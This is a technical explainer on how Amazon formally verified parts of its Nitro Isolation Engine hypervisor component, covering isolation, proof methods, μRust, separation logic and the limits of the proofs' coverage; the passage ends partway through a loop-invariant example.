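# Formal verification of production systems: what Amazon's hypervisor proofs guarantee and what they leave unverified

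## Background: hypervisors, specifications and machine-checked proofs

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a model of a system has a stated property in every state and for every input the model allows. In December 2025 Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, announced that it had done this for the Nitro Isolation Engine, a small component of the software that keeps customers' virtual machines separate. The engine is written in the programming language Rust and runs on all servers with Amazon's Graviton5 processor. Its machine-checked models and proofs now total about 330,000 lines, according to Amazon Science's *EC2’s formally verified “isolation engine” provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation*.

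### What a hypervisor does

A cloud provider rents out virtual machines. Each one looks to the customer like a whole computer, with its own processors, memory and operating system, but several run at once on the same physical server. The software that lets them share the server is called a hypervisor, and each virtual machine it runs is called a guest. Two guests on one server may belong to unrelated companies, and one may belong to an attacker, since anyone with a payment card can rent a virtual machine.

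The hypervisor runs with more privilege than any guest's operating system. Li, Li and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Secure and Formally Verified Linux KVM Hypervisor* that an attacker who exploits a flaw in the hypervisor may therefore reach other guests' data in processor registers, memory, input and output, and the images from which the guests start. A customer's own precautions, such as prompt updates, good passwords and a firewall, offer little protection because the hypervisor sits underneath them. The provider also runs the same hypervisor on thousands of servers, so one programming mistake exposes many customers at once. Mistakes are likely in software as large as KVM, the hypervisor that comes with Linux, which has more than two million lines of code by Li and colleagues' count.

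### Stage-two translation, with two guests

Isolation between guests depends largely on controlling which parts of memory each guest can reach. Programs inside a guest use virtual addresses, and the guest's operating system keeps tables that translate these into what it treats as physical addresses. On a shared server these cannot be the real physical addresses, because every guest expects its own memory to start at address zero. The hypervisor therefore translates them again, into the real ones. *Theory of Multi Core Hypervisor Verification*, by Cohen, Paul and Schmaltz, describes these two levels of translation.

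On Arm processors such as Graviton5, the second-level tables are called stage-two translation tables. Privileged software writes them, and the memory management unit, a circuit in the processor, uses them whenever a guest accesses memory. The Nitro Isolation Engine keeps guests apart mainly by controlling these tables, according to *Nitro Isolation Engine* (Mulligan, 2025), the message that announced the work to programming-language researchers.

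Suppose that memory comes in blocks of equal size, and call a block a page when the guest numbers it and a frame when the hardware does. Two guests might have these entries:

| Guest | Page, as the guest numbers it | Frame in physical memory |
|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 812 |
| B | 7 | 813 |

Both guests use a page 7, but the table maps each to a different physical page. Suppose a bug puts 813 in the first row. When guest A reads its own page 7, as it is allowed to do, it receives guest B's data. Nothing crashes, and no error is reported. If the entry also permits writing, A can change B's data too.

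Even a brief error in the table can expose another guest's data. Li and colleagues give an example in which the function that maps a page first writes the number of the next frame, then immediately overwrites it with the right one. The table is correct when the function returns, so a test that inspects it then will pass. The function holds a lock while it works, but software locks do not constrain the memory management unit. If guest A has a second virtual processor running on another core, that processor can read page 7 before the entry is corrected and obtain B's secrets. Li and colleagues note that under earlier proof techniques, the faulty function would have counted as equivalent to the correct one, because the models left out what the memory management unit does while the function runs.

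### How a proof differs from a test

A test runs the code on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones, but there can be too many possible inputs to test every one. A function of two 64-bit numbers has 2^128 possible inputs, or about 3.4 × 10^38. A billion computers, each running a billion tests a second, would need about 11 trillion years to cover them. A hypervisor's state, which includes tables, registers and memory, is far larger than two numbers.

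A proof gets round this by never choosing an input. Take a function that returns the midpoint of two non-negative whole numbers x and y, rounded down, where x ≤ y. The obvious code computes (x + y) / 2, and it is wrong. A 64-bit register holds numbers only up to 2^64 − 1, so for large x and y the sum overflows. A programmer who tests with small numbers will never notice. The usual repair is to compute x + (y − x) / 2 instead, and the following argument shows that the repair works:

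1. Since x ≤ y, the difference y − x is not negative, and it is at most y, so it fits in 64 bits.
2. Half of that difference, rounded down, is at most y − x. Adding x therefore gives at most y, which also fits.
3. With no overflow anywhere, the machine's arithmetic agrees with ordinary arithmetic, and x + ⌊(y − x)/2⌋ = ⌊(2x + y − x)/2⌋ = ⌊(x + y)/2⌋. (The brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down.)

The argument assumes only that both numbers fit in 64 bits and that x ≤ y. It therefore holds for just over half of the 2^128 pairs, and swapping x and y first covers the rest.

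Saidi draws the same contrast for Amazon's work in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*: testing checks a subset of states and inputs, while verification covers all possible states and inputs of "a formal model of a system". The results therefore apply to the real system only to the extent that the model matches it.

### Specification, model and proof

Every verification result has three parts. The specification is a precise statement of what the system must do. For the midpoint function, it is to return ⌊(x + y)/2⌋ given x ≤ y. The model is the mathematical description that the proof is about, which here includes the claim that the machine's numbers have 64 bits. The proof shows that the model meets the specification.

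A proof can be valid even if its model of the machine is wrong. If the model had used whole numbers of unlimited size, the faulty code (x + y) / 2 would also have passed, and the theorem would have been true of the model but not of real machines. A weak specification can also let wrong code pass. If it required only that the result lie between x and y, a function that always returns x would satisfy it.

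Real projects have had both insecure specifications and incomplete models. Li and colleagues found various bugs in their hypervisor while verifying it. They found most of these only when they tried to prove that the specification kept guests' data private. Proving that the code matched the specification did not expose them, because the specification was itself insecure. *Secure System Virtualization* (Nemati, 2017) describes how Nemati and colleagues broke the isolation between components of a system by measuring the effects of processor caches, which are small, fast memories that different programs share. The attack invalidated the verification of software whose model omitted caches.

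This is why a careful verification paper lists its assumptions. Together they form the proof's trusted base, which is everything that must be correct for the theorem to hold of the real system but that the proof does not establish. *seL4* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009), which reports the verification of an operating-system kernel, assumes that the compiler, assembly code, boot code, cache management and hardware are correct. The boot code alone is about 1,200 lines, according to *What the Proofs Assume*, the seL4 project's current list of assumptions. Saidi gives the Rust compiler and the hardware as examples of what is trusted for the Nitro Isolation Engine.

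The trusted base of a proof is easy to confuse with the trusted computing base of a system, which Nemati defines as all the components critical to establishing and maintaining the system's security. The Nitro Isolation Engine is in Amazon's trusted computing base because the security of customers' data depends on it, but its verified code is outside the proof's trusted base because that code is what the proof is about.

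### Proof assistants and their kernels

It is impractical to check 330,000 lines of mathematics by reading them, so Amazon used a proof assistant, Isabelle/HOL. A proof assistant is software in which people or programs build proofs, and it verifies every step. HOL stands for higher-order logic, a language in which statements can range over functions and sets as well as numbers.

A proof assistant is itself a large program, but the reason to trust it is that only a small part, the proof kernel (unrelated to an operating-system kernel), can create theorems. This design comes from Edinburgh LCF, a system that Robin Milner and colleagues built in the 1970s, and *From LCF to Isabelle/HOL* (Paulson, Nipkow and Wenzel, 2019) traces its history. Inside the program, "theorem" is a data type, and only the logic's inference rules can produce a value of that type. One such rule derives "B" from "A" and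 "A implies B". The programming language's type checker rejects any other code that tries to create a theorem.

Code outside the kernel can then be as complex as its programmers like. This includes tactics, which are programs that carry out proof steps automatically. A tactic with a bug may get stuck or fail to produce the intended theorem, but it cannot produce a false one. Milner also wanted to save memory. His early experiments kept running out of it, and protecting theorems in this way let the machine store their statements and discard the proofs.

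The kernel itself could still contain an error. Klein and colleagues answer that Isabelle can write out its proofs in a form that a small, separate program can check. Proofs are also quick to rerun. *Isabelle/HOL*, an Amazon article about the tool, reports that an off-the-shelf laptop checked a 250,000-line version of the Nitro proof in half an hour.

So people need not reread the proof, but they do need to read the specification and the assumptions, because no software can check whether a theorem is the one its users wanted. According to the same Amazon article, the specifications of the hypervisor's processor, hypercalls (requests to perform a privileged operation) and security properties take up much of that quarter of a million lines. Not all of them need the same scrutiny. The specification of an internal function is usually an intermediate step. If it is too strong for the code to satisfy,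 its own proof fails, and if it is too weak, a later proof that relies on it fails. People must still judge the final security statement and the models of the processor and the programming language, because a mistake in these need not make any proof fail.

### Three families of tools

Verification tools trade expressiveness against automation. Powerful automatic solvers exist for simple logics, but full automation is not available for higher-order logic, so people have to help with the proofs.

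In interactive proof, a person states the theorem and guides the argument in a proof assistant such as Isabelle/HOL, Rocq (formerly Coq) or Lean, while tactics fill in the routine steps. Klein and colleagues acknowledge that this takes human creativity. However, the method is not limited to particular properties or to systems with finitely many states.

To use an automatic program verifier, a programmer annotates the code with three kinds of conditions: what must hold before a function runs, what must hold afterwards, and what must always be true of a data structure. The tool turns the code and annotations into logical formulas and passes them to a solver, which searches for a proof or a counterexample. Microsoft's VCC, a verifier for C, works this way (Cohen, Dahlweid and colleagues, 2009). It needed about 25 seconds for an average function. Sometimes the solver finds neither in reasonable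 time, and the engineer has to work out why. One successful proof took about fourteen hours before the team improved its tools. Users must also trust more software than with a proof kernel; Cohen, Paul and Schmaltz count the soundness of VCC itself among the things that someone has to prove.

Bounded model checking requires the least work from the user. The tool explores every execution up to a fixed limit, such as every run in which a loop repeats at most ten times, and reports any failure it finds. It is good at catching bugs early, but a clean result does not rule out failures in runs where the loop repeats more than ten times.

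Mulligan describes Kani, a bounded model checker for Rust, as part of Amazon's routine engineering practice. The main proofs are in Isabelle/HOL. For the locks and barriers that coordinate processor cores, the team used Verus, an automatic verifier for Rust, and Iris, a framework for interactive proofs about concurrent programs.

### From Hyper-V to Amazon's announcement

Attempts to verify hypervisors and operating-system kernels go back well before Amazon's:

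- 2007–2010: Researchers from Microsoft and the German project Verisoft XT used VCC to verify crucial portions of Hyper-V, a commercial hypervisor with about 100,000 lines of C, but finished without an overall theory of what makes a multi-core hypervisor correct.
- 2009: Klein and colleagues proved in Isabelle/HOL that seL4, a general-purpose operating-system kernel with 8,700 lines of C, does exactly what its specification requires when it runs on a single processor.
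- 2016: A group at Yale verified CertiKOS, a kernel of about 6,500 lines that runs on several processors at once.
- 2021: Li and colleagues at Columbia University produced SeKVM by moving the protection of guests in KVM into a core of 3,800 lines, and proved in Rocq that this core keeps guests' data confidential and intact whatever the rest of KVM does.
- December 2025: Amazon announced the Nitro Isolation Engine together with its Graviton5 processor.

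The verified systems on this list are small. The Hyper-V project was the only attempt to verify a large commercial hypervisor whose code had not been written for verification, and by June 2009 fourteen engineers had verified about a fifth of it. SeKVM got around the size problem by shrinking the part of the hypervisor that needs a proof.

Amazon (2025) publicly announced its hypervisor proofs on 4 December. In a message five days later, Mulligan credited seL4, CertiKOS and SeKVM as inspirations and put the models and proofs at around 260,000 lines, a figure that has since grown by more than a quarter. Saidi calls the result the first formally verified cloud hypervisor, which is generous because the proofs cover only one component of the hypervisor and, within it, only the hypercalls that bring up, run and tear down a guest.

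## How Amazon split its hypervisor so that part of it could be proved

For Graviton5, Amazon moved control over guests' memory from its existing hypervisor to a new component, the Nitro Isolation Engine. The proofs cover only the new component, so their value to a customer depends on how Amazon divided responsibilities between the two.

### The hypervisor before the split

Amazon's cloud servers used to run much of their management software on the same processor as customers' virtual machines, in a privileged area called Dom0. According to AWS's *The Nitro System journey*, Amazon gradually moved these functions onto separate, purpose-built processors. The C5 instance type, a kind of virtual machine that customers could rent from 2017, had no Dom0. Its main processor instead ran a small custom hypervisor based on KVM.

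AWS describes the Nitro Hypervisor as "deliberately minimized and firmware-like". It has no shell and no remote login (Wilson, 2026, *Overview of the AWS Nitro System*), so Amazon's own staff cannot log in to a server.

The hypervisor was small, but besides keeping guests apart it contained business logic, device drivers and features specific to Amazon's cloud. Amazon Science acknowledges that it was not designed for verification. Its length was part of the difficulty, but a proof of isolation also has to cover any code with enough privilege to break isolation. If a device driver can write the stage-two tables, for example, a stray write in that driver can give one guest another's memory. The proof would then have to cover the driver and everything else that runs at the same privilege level.

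### Who does what on a Graviton5 server

Mulligan describes the engine as sitting beneath the Nitro Hypervisor, with more privilege. The hypervisor still creates virtual machines, allocates resources, schedules the machines and migrates them from one server to another, but it no longer has direct access to the guests. For anything that involves a guest's memory, processor registers or devices, it must make a hypercall to the engine, which checks the request before acting on it. Saidi calls the engine the only component that mediates access to customer data.

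The boundary therefore protects a guest from the hypervisor as well as from other guests. An attacker who takes over the hypervisor through a faulty driver can still reach a guest's data only through the engine's hypercalls.

When a guest is migrated, for example, the hypervisor decides to move it, but copying the guest's memory touches guest state, so the copying has to go through the engine. The division does not guarantee that a guest will be scheduled. A faulty or hostile hypervisor could never give a guest any processor time, and the engine would not prevent this. Amazon's security theorems don't rule it out either, because they cover confidentiality and integrity, not availability.

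Amazon made the first Graviton5 instance types, M9g and M9gd, generally available on 10 June 2026, half a year after the announcement, as Wheatley (2026) reported the same day in *AWS' powerful Graviton5 CPU makes its debut in new M9g and M9gd*. The compute-optimised C9g and C9gd had followed by 2 July (Mitchell, 2026, *AWS launches Graviton5-based EC2 C9g & C9gd instances*), and the memory-optimised R9g and R9gd by 1 September (Mitchell, 2026, *AWS launches Graviton5-powered R9g cloud instances*). The engine is always on for these machines, so customers do not have to request it. M9g and M9gd were the first instance types to use it, so customers on older types depend on the hypervisor alone.

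### One request, step by step

In the earlier example, guest A's page 7 is in frame 812 and guest B's is in frame 813. Suppose guest A needs more memory and the hypervisor is about to put guest A's page 8 in frame 900.

Amazon has outlined how such a request works: the hypervisor makes it, and the engine checks it and then acts. Li and colleagues print a simplified version of the function that does the last step in SeKVM. The sequence below combines the two accounts. The checks in step 3 illustrate the minimum that isolation requires and are not copied from Amazon's code.

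1. The hypervisor picks frame 900 from its list of free frames. It has no access to guest A's stage-two table, so it cannot write the entry itself.
2. It makes a hypercall with three arguments: guest A, page 8, frame 900. The processor switches to the engine.
3. The engine compares the request with its own records. Guest A must exist, and frame 900 must be free, which means that it belongs neither to another guest nor to the engine. The hypervisor's list plays no part in this check, since the list may be wrong.
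4. The engine records guest A as the owner of frame 900. By this point nothing of the previous owner's data may remain in the frame. Amazon Science gives the scrubbing of guest memory before reuse as an example of what its security theorems require.
5. The engine locks guest A's table. In Li and colleagues' version the table has two levels, so the function first reads the upper level to find the part of the lower level that covers page 8. It then writes 900 into the entry there and releases the lock.
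6. The engine reports success, and the hypervisor carries on. From now on the memory management unit sends guest A's accesses to page 8 to frame 900.

If the hypervisor specifies frame 813 instead, the check in step 3 fails because guest B owns that frame. The engine returns an error and leaves the table unchanged, whether the request came from a programming mistake or an attacker.

Guests can also reach privileged code, though less directly. When a guest tries to do something that it may not do alone, the processor suspends it and transfers control to more privileged software. This is called a trap. Arm's virtualization guide (2019) explains how hypervisors use traps to emulate operations. For instance, a virtual processor might try to switch itself on. It must already be running to make the request, so the engine returns an error code indicating that it is already on and changes nothing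 else.

### Rushby's separation kernel

The idea behind the split dates back to at least 1981, when the computer scientist John Rushby introduced the term "separation kernel" for a minimal part of an operating system that divides a machine into isolated compartments. Amazon Science describes the engine as a separation kernel and summarizes the principle as separating policy from mechanism. Policy covers choices such as which virtual machines to run, when, and with how much memory. Mechanism is the code that enforces the boundaries between the machines, regardless of those choices.

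A toy version of the engine shows why this makes the proof smaller. Let every frame have exactly one owner: a guest, the engine, or nobody, in which case the frame is free. The property to maintain is this:

*If guest g's table maps any page to frame f, then g owns f.*

Since a frame cannot have two owners, two guests' tables can never lead to the same frame while this holds. Now consider a hypercall map(g, p, f), which does nothing unless f is free. If f is free, the call makes g its owner and then writes f into g's table at page p. Assume that the property held before the call, and look at any entry in any table afterwards:

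- If it is the new entry, it leads to f, and g owns f because the call has just recorded that.
- If it is an older entry, it belongs to some guest h and leads to some frame e. The property held before, so h owned e. But f was free, so e is not f, and the call has not changed e's owner.

The property still holds either way. It also holds when the server starts, because there are no guests and no entries. If every other hypercall also preserves it, then by induction it holds after any sequence of hypercalls.

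This argument does not depend on the hypervisor's code. The proof holds even if the scheduler is broken or malicious, because the scheduler can only choose which hypercall comes next. An engine with thirty hypercalls needs thirty proofs of this kind, however much policy code runs above it, and Amazon can rewrite the scheduler without redoing any of them.

Inside a verified program, a function can assume its arguments are valid because somebody has proved that its callers pass only valid ones. Nobody has proved anything about the hypervisor, which calls the engine, so the engine has to check its arguments at run time.

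Proofs about the real engine are much harder than this. The call that frees a frame must first remove every table entry that leads to it, or the old owner keeps access. Another core can use a table entry as soon as the engine writes it, so the frame must be clean and its ownership settled before the write. Registers and devices also carry data, and guests sometimes share data on purpose. None of these complications requires the proof to cover the scheduler.

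### SeKVM made the same cut in existing code

Li and colleagues split a hypervisor this way in SeKVM four years before Amazon's announcement. They divided the Arm version of KVM into KCore and KServ. KCore, with 3,400 lines of C and 400 of assembly, handles every interaction with a guest. KServ contains everything else, including the host's entire Linux kernel. Arm's virtualization hardware lets KCore run with more privilege than KServ. The team calls this method microverification. It changes a commodity system just enough that a proof about a small core establishes a property of the whole system.

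The main result, stated as noninterference, is that a guest's data stays confidential and intact whatever KServ and the other guests do. The data is confidential if changing it does not affect how KServ and the other guests behave. It is intact if nothing KServ or the other guests do affects how the guest behaves when it works on that data. The proof holds for any implementation of KServ, so updates to Linux outside KCore do not invalidate it.

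Taken literally, the confidentiality half would forbid a guest from saving even encrypted data to a disk, because the data passes through KServ and the encrypted bytes depend on the private ones. In their proof, Li and colleagues therefore replace each value that a guest releases on purpose with the next number from what they call a data oracle. These numbers depend only on the state of whoever reads them, so they carry no information about the guest. If the private data still influences anyone else after this substitution, there is a leak. The result does not cover side channels, such as the cache measurements described earlier, and it assumes that the compiler and the machine model are correct.

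Amazon presents its engine as a new design. Mulligan writes that the team had verification in mind "from the first line of code". The team could therefore choose Rust and avoid features of the language that would have complicated the proofs, whereas Li and colleagues had to work with the C and assembly of an existing hypervisor.

Amazon's engine is new, but the hypervisor above it began as a version of KVM, so the system as a whole is also a retrofit. Mohamed Mediouni, a hypervisor engineer at AWS, called the result "in practice, a replacement to KVM", in a comment that InfoQ (2026) reported.

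Li and colleagues object to designing systems for verification because such systems usually lack basic features. That criticism is fair for a system built from scratch that has to be used on its own, but it has less force against Amazon, which kept its complicated features in the unverified hypervisor, just as SeKVM kept its own in KServ. SeKVM's approach has the practical advantage of needing only modest changes to KVM, while Amazon's has the advantage of a core whose code suits the proof tools.

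In the older project, Li and colleagues proved all of KCore correct against its specification, and they assumed an attacker who may control devices that read and write memory directly. Amazon's proofs, by contrast, do not yet cover the whole engine.

### What the proofs cover

Amazon has become more precise about what its proofs cover. In December 2025 Mulligan wrote that the engine "behaves as specified for all operations" and said the models and proofs came to around 260,000 lines. Nathan Chong and Robert Dockins, two members of the team, used the same figure and nearly the same words in the abstract of a 2026 talk.

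When the engine became generally available in June 2026, the figure had risen to 330,000 lines, but Saidi described the coverage more narrowly, as the hypercalls for bringing up, running and tearing down a virtual machine. The most exact list comes from Chong, Dockins and colleagues, in the abstract of a talk for the 2026 conference on Interactive Theorem Proving:

| Part of the engine | What it does | Proof coverage in 2026 |
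|---|---|---|
| Core virtual-machine management | Brings up, runs and tears down guests | Yes |
| Guest power management | Handles requests such as switching on a virtual processor | Yes |
| Utility hypercalls | Handle miscellaneous requests | "Various" calls |
| Abort handling | Responds when a guest's memory access fails | A subset |
| PCI device management | Connects guests to devices such as network and storage cards | Still to come |
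| Virtual interrupt controller | Delivers signals from devices and timers to guests | Still to come |

The first wording was probably loose, since coverage is unlikely to have shrunk while the proofs grew by 70,000 lines. In the same abstract, Chong and colleagues repeat that the system behaves as specified for all operations, with abort handling as one example, but a few sentences later they limit the coverage of abort handling to a subset. "All operations" is best read as "all operations specified and proved so far".

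The count of 330,000 lines doesn't show how much the proofs cover. It includes models of the processor and the programming language, which a team needs before it can prove anything about the first hypercall, so Wilson's slides are not quite right to describe the whole count as lines of proof.

The unverified parts matter for isolation. Many PCI devices can read and write memory without going through the processor, so connecting a device to the wrong guest could expose data even if every stage-two table is correct. Guest actions trigger abort handling, so an attacker who rents a virtual machine can make it run at will. The unverified code is also part of the privileged engine. A bad enough bug in it could corrupt the tables that the verified code maintains, although Rust's rules make stray writes much less likely than in C.

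Saidi accordingly says that the engine maintains isolation "for any sequence of events covered by the verification". A guest with a disk and a network connection needs devices and interrupts, so running an ordinary guest probably involves events that the theorem does not cover. Amazon relies on testing for these events, and Saidi presents testing as the complement to proof in areas that the team has not verified yet.

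Amazon does not appear to have announced any wider coverage since then. *Developing provably correct Rust code with Verus* (Parno, August 2026) describes a tool that the company uses on key components of the engine, but Mulligan had already mentioned that work the previous December. *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote* (Haranas, 2026), an account of the main speech at Amazon's next annual conference, on 1 December 2026, includes a new generation of Nitro networking hardware but does not mention the proofs.

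### Was it the first?

Amazon has made both a broad and a narrow claim to be first. Saidi's version, mentioned earlier, covers all cloud hypervisors. In the body of its article, Amazon Science claims only that no commercial cloud had put a verified hypervisor into service before.

Amazon seems to have been the first to put a hypervisor with machine-checked isolation proofs into a commercial cloud. The other serious candidates are SeKVM and Hyper-V. Li and colleagues described their 2021 work on SeKVM as the first machine-checked security proof for a commodity multiprocessor hypervisor, and their theorem gives them a good case, but SeKVM is a university project and Amazon's claim is about commercial deployment. Microsoft uses Hyper-V in its own cloud, but the project to verify it ended without a theorem about the isolation of guests.

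Verifying one component can be enough to justify the name "formally verified hypervisor". As SeKVM shows, if every access to a guest goes through the core, a proof about the core establishes isolation for the whole hypervisor. But the proof must cover everything in the core that could break isolation, and Amazon's proofs don't yet do so. Saidi promises to extend them to all major components of the engine that affect security. Until they include PCI device management and the rest of abort handling, it would be more accurate to call Nitro the first commercial cloud hypervisor with a partly verified isolation core.

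## From Rust code to a theorem about its behaviour

The basic result for the hypercalls that Amazon has verified is functional correctness, which means the code behaves exactly as specified. Isabelle/HOL works with mathematical functions, not Rust programs, so the team first had to give the code a mathematical meaning.

### Rust programs as mathematical functions

The engine uses a restricted subset of Rust that Amazon calls μRust ("micro Rust"). μRust keeps the fixed-width integers, structures, arrays, references, function calls, branches and loops that make up most low-level code. The team excluded advanced features, and Amazon Science gives traits and dynamic dispatch as examples. A trait is a set of functions that different data types can implement in their own way. With dynamic dispatch, the program picks one of those implementations only when it runs. A line such as `device.reset()`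 could then run any of several functions, and a proof about that line would have to cover them all.

Gäher, Lafeychine and colleagues (2026) showed that a verifier can handle such features. They added support for traits, closures and iterators to RefinedRust, another tool for verifying Rust, and used it on parts of a real security monitor, including the code that allocates its memory pages. Amazon was writing new code, so it could avoid these features.

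There are two common ways to represent a programming language inside a proof assistant. A deep embedding stores each program as data, in the form of a tree of symbols, and defines a separate function that interprets the tree. A shallow embedding has no tree and turns each program directly into a function of the host logic. Amazon chose a shallow embedding, which it published in 2025 as part of an open-source library called AutoCorrode. One of the library's source files, Amazon's *Theory Shallow_Micro_Rust.Core_Expression*, defines a μRust expression as a function that takes a state, including the contents of memory, and gives one of four outcomes:

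- success, with a value and a new state
- an early return from the surrounding function, also with a value and a new state
- an abort, with a reason such as a panic, a failed assertion or a dangling pointer (a reference to memory that is no longer valid)
- a yield, which pauses the computation until something outside it supplies an answer

The expression `3`, for instance, is the function that maps every state s to "success, with value 3 and state s". The expression `panic!` maps every state to an abort. To run two expressions in sequence, the model passes the first one's resulting state to the second, unless the first aborts or returns early. Yields let the model leave a choice open. For example, one construct evaluates two expressions in an unspecified order, and a proof about it must hold for both orders.

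With a shallow embedding, μRust uses the types of higher-order logic. Isabelle's type checker therefore rejects a program that adds a number to a truth value, and existing theorems about numbers and lists apply immediately. But theorems cannot refer to a program's text, so nobody could use this embedding alone to prove, for example, that a compiler translates every μRust program correctly.

Amazon also defined a notation that makes μRust code inside Isabelle look much like ordinary Rust, according to AWS Labs' *AutoCorrode* documentation. These proofs do not establish whether the μRust code also behaves like the Rust that Amazon compiles and ships.

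### Contracts and total correctness

The specification of a μRust function is a contract. It consists of a precondition, which describes the states in which the function may start, and a postcondition, which describes the state and result when it finishes.

Amazon's contracts require total correctness, meaning that from every state that satisfies the precondition, the function terminates in a state that satisfies the postcondition. Partial correctness is weaker because it covers only the runs that terminate, so a function that always loops forever would meet any contract. Partial correctness would be a poor standard for a hypervisor, because an endless loop in privileged code can take a processor core out of use.

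Becker, Chong and colleagues note in the abstract of their 2026 conference talk on the engine that total correctness also establishes memory safety, termination and the absence of runtime errors. Termination is part of the definition of total correctness, and the other two follow from how the model treats failure. An ordinary contract permits no aborts, so the proof has to show that none can happen. Aborts include panics, such as when Rust code tries to take the value out of an empty `Option`, and attempts to follow a dangling pointer. Mulligan adds that the modelling assumptions must be accurate for these guarantees to hold.

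The guarantee against runtime errors also has an exception, at least in the published library. Amazon's *Theory Shallow_Separation_Logic.Weakest_Precondition*, the file that contains the main proof rules, treats the construct `fatal!` differently from `panic!`. Under an ordinary contract, a proof must show that the program can never reach a `panic!`, but a `fatal!` satisfies any postcondition if the proof's context treats it as ending the run. This is a reasonable way to model code that deliberately stops when it can't safely continue, but it lets a function meet its contract by stopping instead of delivering the result. How much a contract guarantees therefore depends partly on whether and where the code uses `fatal!`.

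### Separation logic, with two references to swap

A contract for low-level code has to describe memory, and references make that awkward. Suppose a program writes 1 through reference a and then 2 through reference b. Afterwards a holds 1 if the references point to different memory cells, but 2 if they point to the same cell. The second case is called aliasing, and the university lecture notes *Separation Logic (theory)* present it as the main difficulty in reasoning about pointers. To rule it out in ordinary logic, the precondition would have to state that each pair of references is distinct, and 20 references form 190 pairs. The postcondition would also have to list everything the program leaves unchanged.

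Separation logic deals with both problems through its notation. The points-to assertion a ↦ 5 describes a piece of memory in which cell a holds 5. The separating conjunction P ∗ Q describes memory that splits into two non-overlapping parts, one satisfying P and the other Q. So a ↦ 5 ∗ b ↦ 9 already implies that a and b are different cells, and a ↦ 5 ∗ a ↦ 5 can never be true, because cell a cannot lie in both parts. Describing 20 distinct references takes only 20 points-to assertions joined by ∗.

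Amazon's *Theory Micro_Rust_Examples.Crush_Examples*, a tutorial file in the same library, verifies a function that swaps the contents of two references. With 5 and 9 as the starting values, the proof goes like this:

| Line of code | What holds after it |
|---|---|
| Start | a ↦ 5 ∗ b ↦ 9 |
| `let x = *a;` | a ↦ 5 ∗ b ↦ 9, and x = 5 |
| `let y = *b;` | a ↦ 5 ∗ b ↦ 9, and x = 5, y = 9 |
| `*a = y;` | a ↦ 9 ∗ b ↦ 9, and x = 5, y = 9 |
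| `*b = x;` | a ↦ 5 + 4 ∗ b ↦ 5, that is, a ↦ 9 ∗ b ↦ 5 |

The write to a replaces a ↦ 5 with a ↦ 9 and leaves the assertion about b unchanged. This is valid because ∗ guarantees that a and b are different cells. Amazon's proof uses arbitrary values instead of 5 and 9, so it covers every pair of values. The proof takes dozens of elementary steps even for these four lines, but a tactic carries them out automatically.

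Amazon's points-to assertion also records the cell's raw contents alongside the value they represent. If the model treats memory as bytes, the raw contents are a list of bytes, and the value might be the number those bytes encode. AWS Labs point out that the same reasoning about references then works for both byte-level memory and a more abstract store.

The contract for the swap mentions only two cells, although a real machine has billions. The frame rule extends the contract to the rest of memory. If a piece of code takes memory from P to Q, it also takes memory from P ∗ R to Q ∗ R, for any R. *Enabling Concise and Modular Specifications in Separation Logic* (Jensen, 2014) explains that a program leaves unmodified all data outside its minimal footprint. If a third cell c holds 7 before the swap, the frame rule shows that it still holds 7 afterwards, without a new proof about the swap. In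 the same way, R could describe guest B's table while the engine changes guest A's.

### Weakest preconditions

Amazon's proofs work backwards from the postcondition, whereas the table above follows the swap forwards. The weakest precondition, WP(code, Q), is the least restrictive condition on the starting state that guarantees the postcondition Q after the code runs. A function is verified if its contract's precondition implies the weakest precondition of its body. The practical reason for working this way, according to the Software Foundations textbook chapter *Semantics of Weakest Preconditions*, is that it greatly reduces the number of general-purpose rules, and therefore tactics, that a proof needs.

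Each construct in the language has its own rule:

- Assignment: WP(x = E, Q) is Q with E in place of x. To have x > 10 after `x = x + 3`, x must be greater than 7 before it, overflow aside. To write a value v through a reference r, the program must already have cell r, and Q must hold once r ↦ v replaces the old assertion about that cell.
- Sequence: for `e; f`, first work out WP(f, Q), then use the answer as the postcondition for e. This gives WP(e, WP(f, Q)).
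- Branching: for `if c { t } else { f }`, the condition is WP(t, Q) when c is true and WP(f, Q) when it is false.

Operations that can fail add obligations of their own. For unsigned n-bit numbers, Amazon has these rules:

| Operation | What the proof must establish first |
|---|---|
| x + y | x + y < 2^n |
| x − y | y ≤ x |
| x × y | x × y < 2^n |
| x / y, or the remainder | y ≠ 0 |
| Shifting x by k bits | k < n |

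Each of these rules is a theorem that Isabelle has checked against the definition of μRust, so a user does not have to trust them, whereas a user of VCC has to trust its translation of code into formulas.

For an addition of two unsigned 8-bit numbers, the rule requires x + y ≤ 255, because 255 is the largest value the type can hold. If a function adds 200 and 100, the obligation is 300 ≤ 255, which is false, so no automation can prove it. The false obligation corresponds to a real bug, since Rust code compiled with overflow checks would panic at the addition, and without them it would store 300 − 256 = 44.

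The programmer can repair the contract or the code. A precondition that x and y are each at most 100 would suffice, because the sum is then at most 200, but every caller would have to prove that its arguments are that small. Alternatively, the function could cap the result:

`if x > 255 - y { 255 } else { x + y }`

Let the postcondition be that the result is the smaller of x + y and 255. The rules then leave three things to prove:

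1. The subtraction requires y ≤ 255, which holds for every 8-bit number.
2. If x > 255 − y, the result is 255. In that case the true sum is more than 255, so 255 is indeed the smaller.
3. Otherwise the addition requires x + y ≤ 255. The condition was false, so x ≤ 255 − y, and the requirement follows. The result is the sum itself, which is the smaller of the two or equal to 255.

This version needs no precondition. For 200 and 100 it compares 200 with 155 and returns 255.

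The same rules reproduce the midpoint argument from the background section. The expression x + (y − x) / 2 generates the obligations x ≤ y, 2 ≠ 0 and x + (y − x) / 2 < 2^64, which all follow from x ≤ y and the fact that x and y are 64-bit numbers. The faulty version, (x + y) / 2, generates the obligation x + y < 2^64, which can be false under the same assumptions.

### Loops need an invariant

Working backwards through a loop is harder, because the body may run any number of times. Unrolling the loop, as a bounded model checker does, covers only runs up to a fixed number of iterations.

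The standard solution is a loop invariant, a condition that holds before the first iteration and that every iteration preserves. The University of Washington's *Practice*, a set of 2026 lecture notes, needs only one invariant to verify a function that sums the numbers up to n for every input. Suppose a program adds the numbers 1 to n into an 8-bit variable s, which starts at zero. The precondition has to be n ≤ 22, because the numbers up to 22 add up to 253 and adding 23 would give 276. For the invariant, take "after i numbers, s = i(i + 1)/2". The proof has three parts:

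1. At the start i = 0 and s = 0, so the invariant holds.
2. The next iteration adds i + 1, and the new sum is i(i + 1)/2 + (i + 1) = (i + 1)(i + 2)/2. This is the invariant for i + 1. Since i + 1 is at most 22, the sum is at most 253, and the addition cannot overflow.
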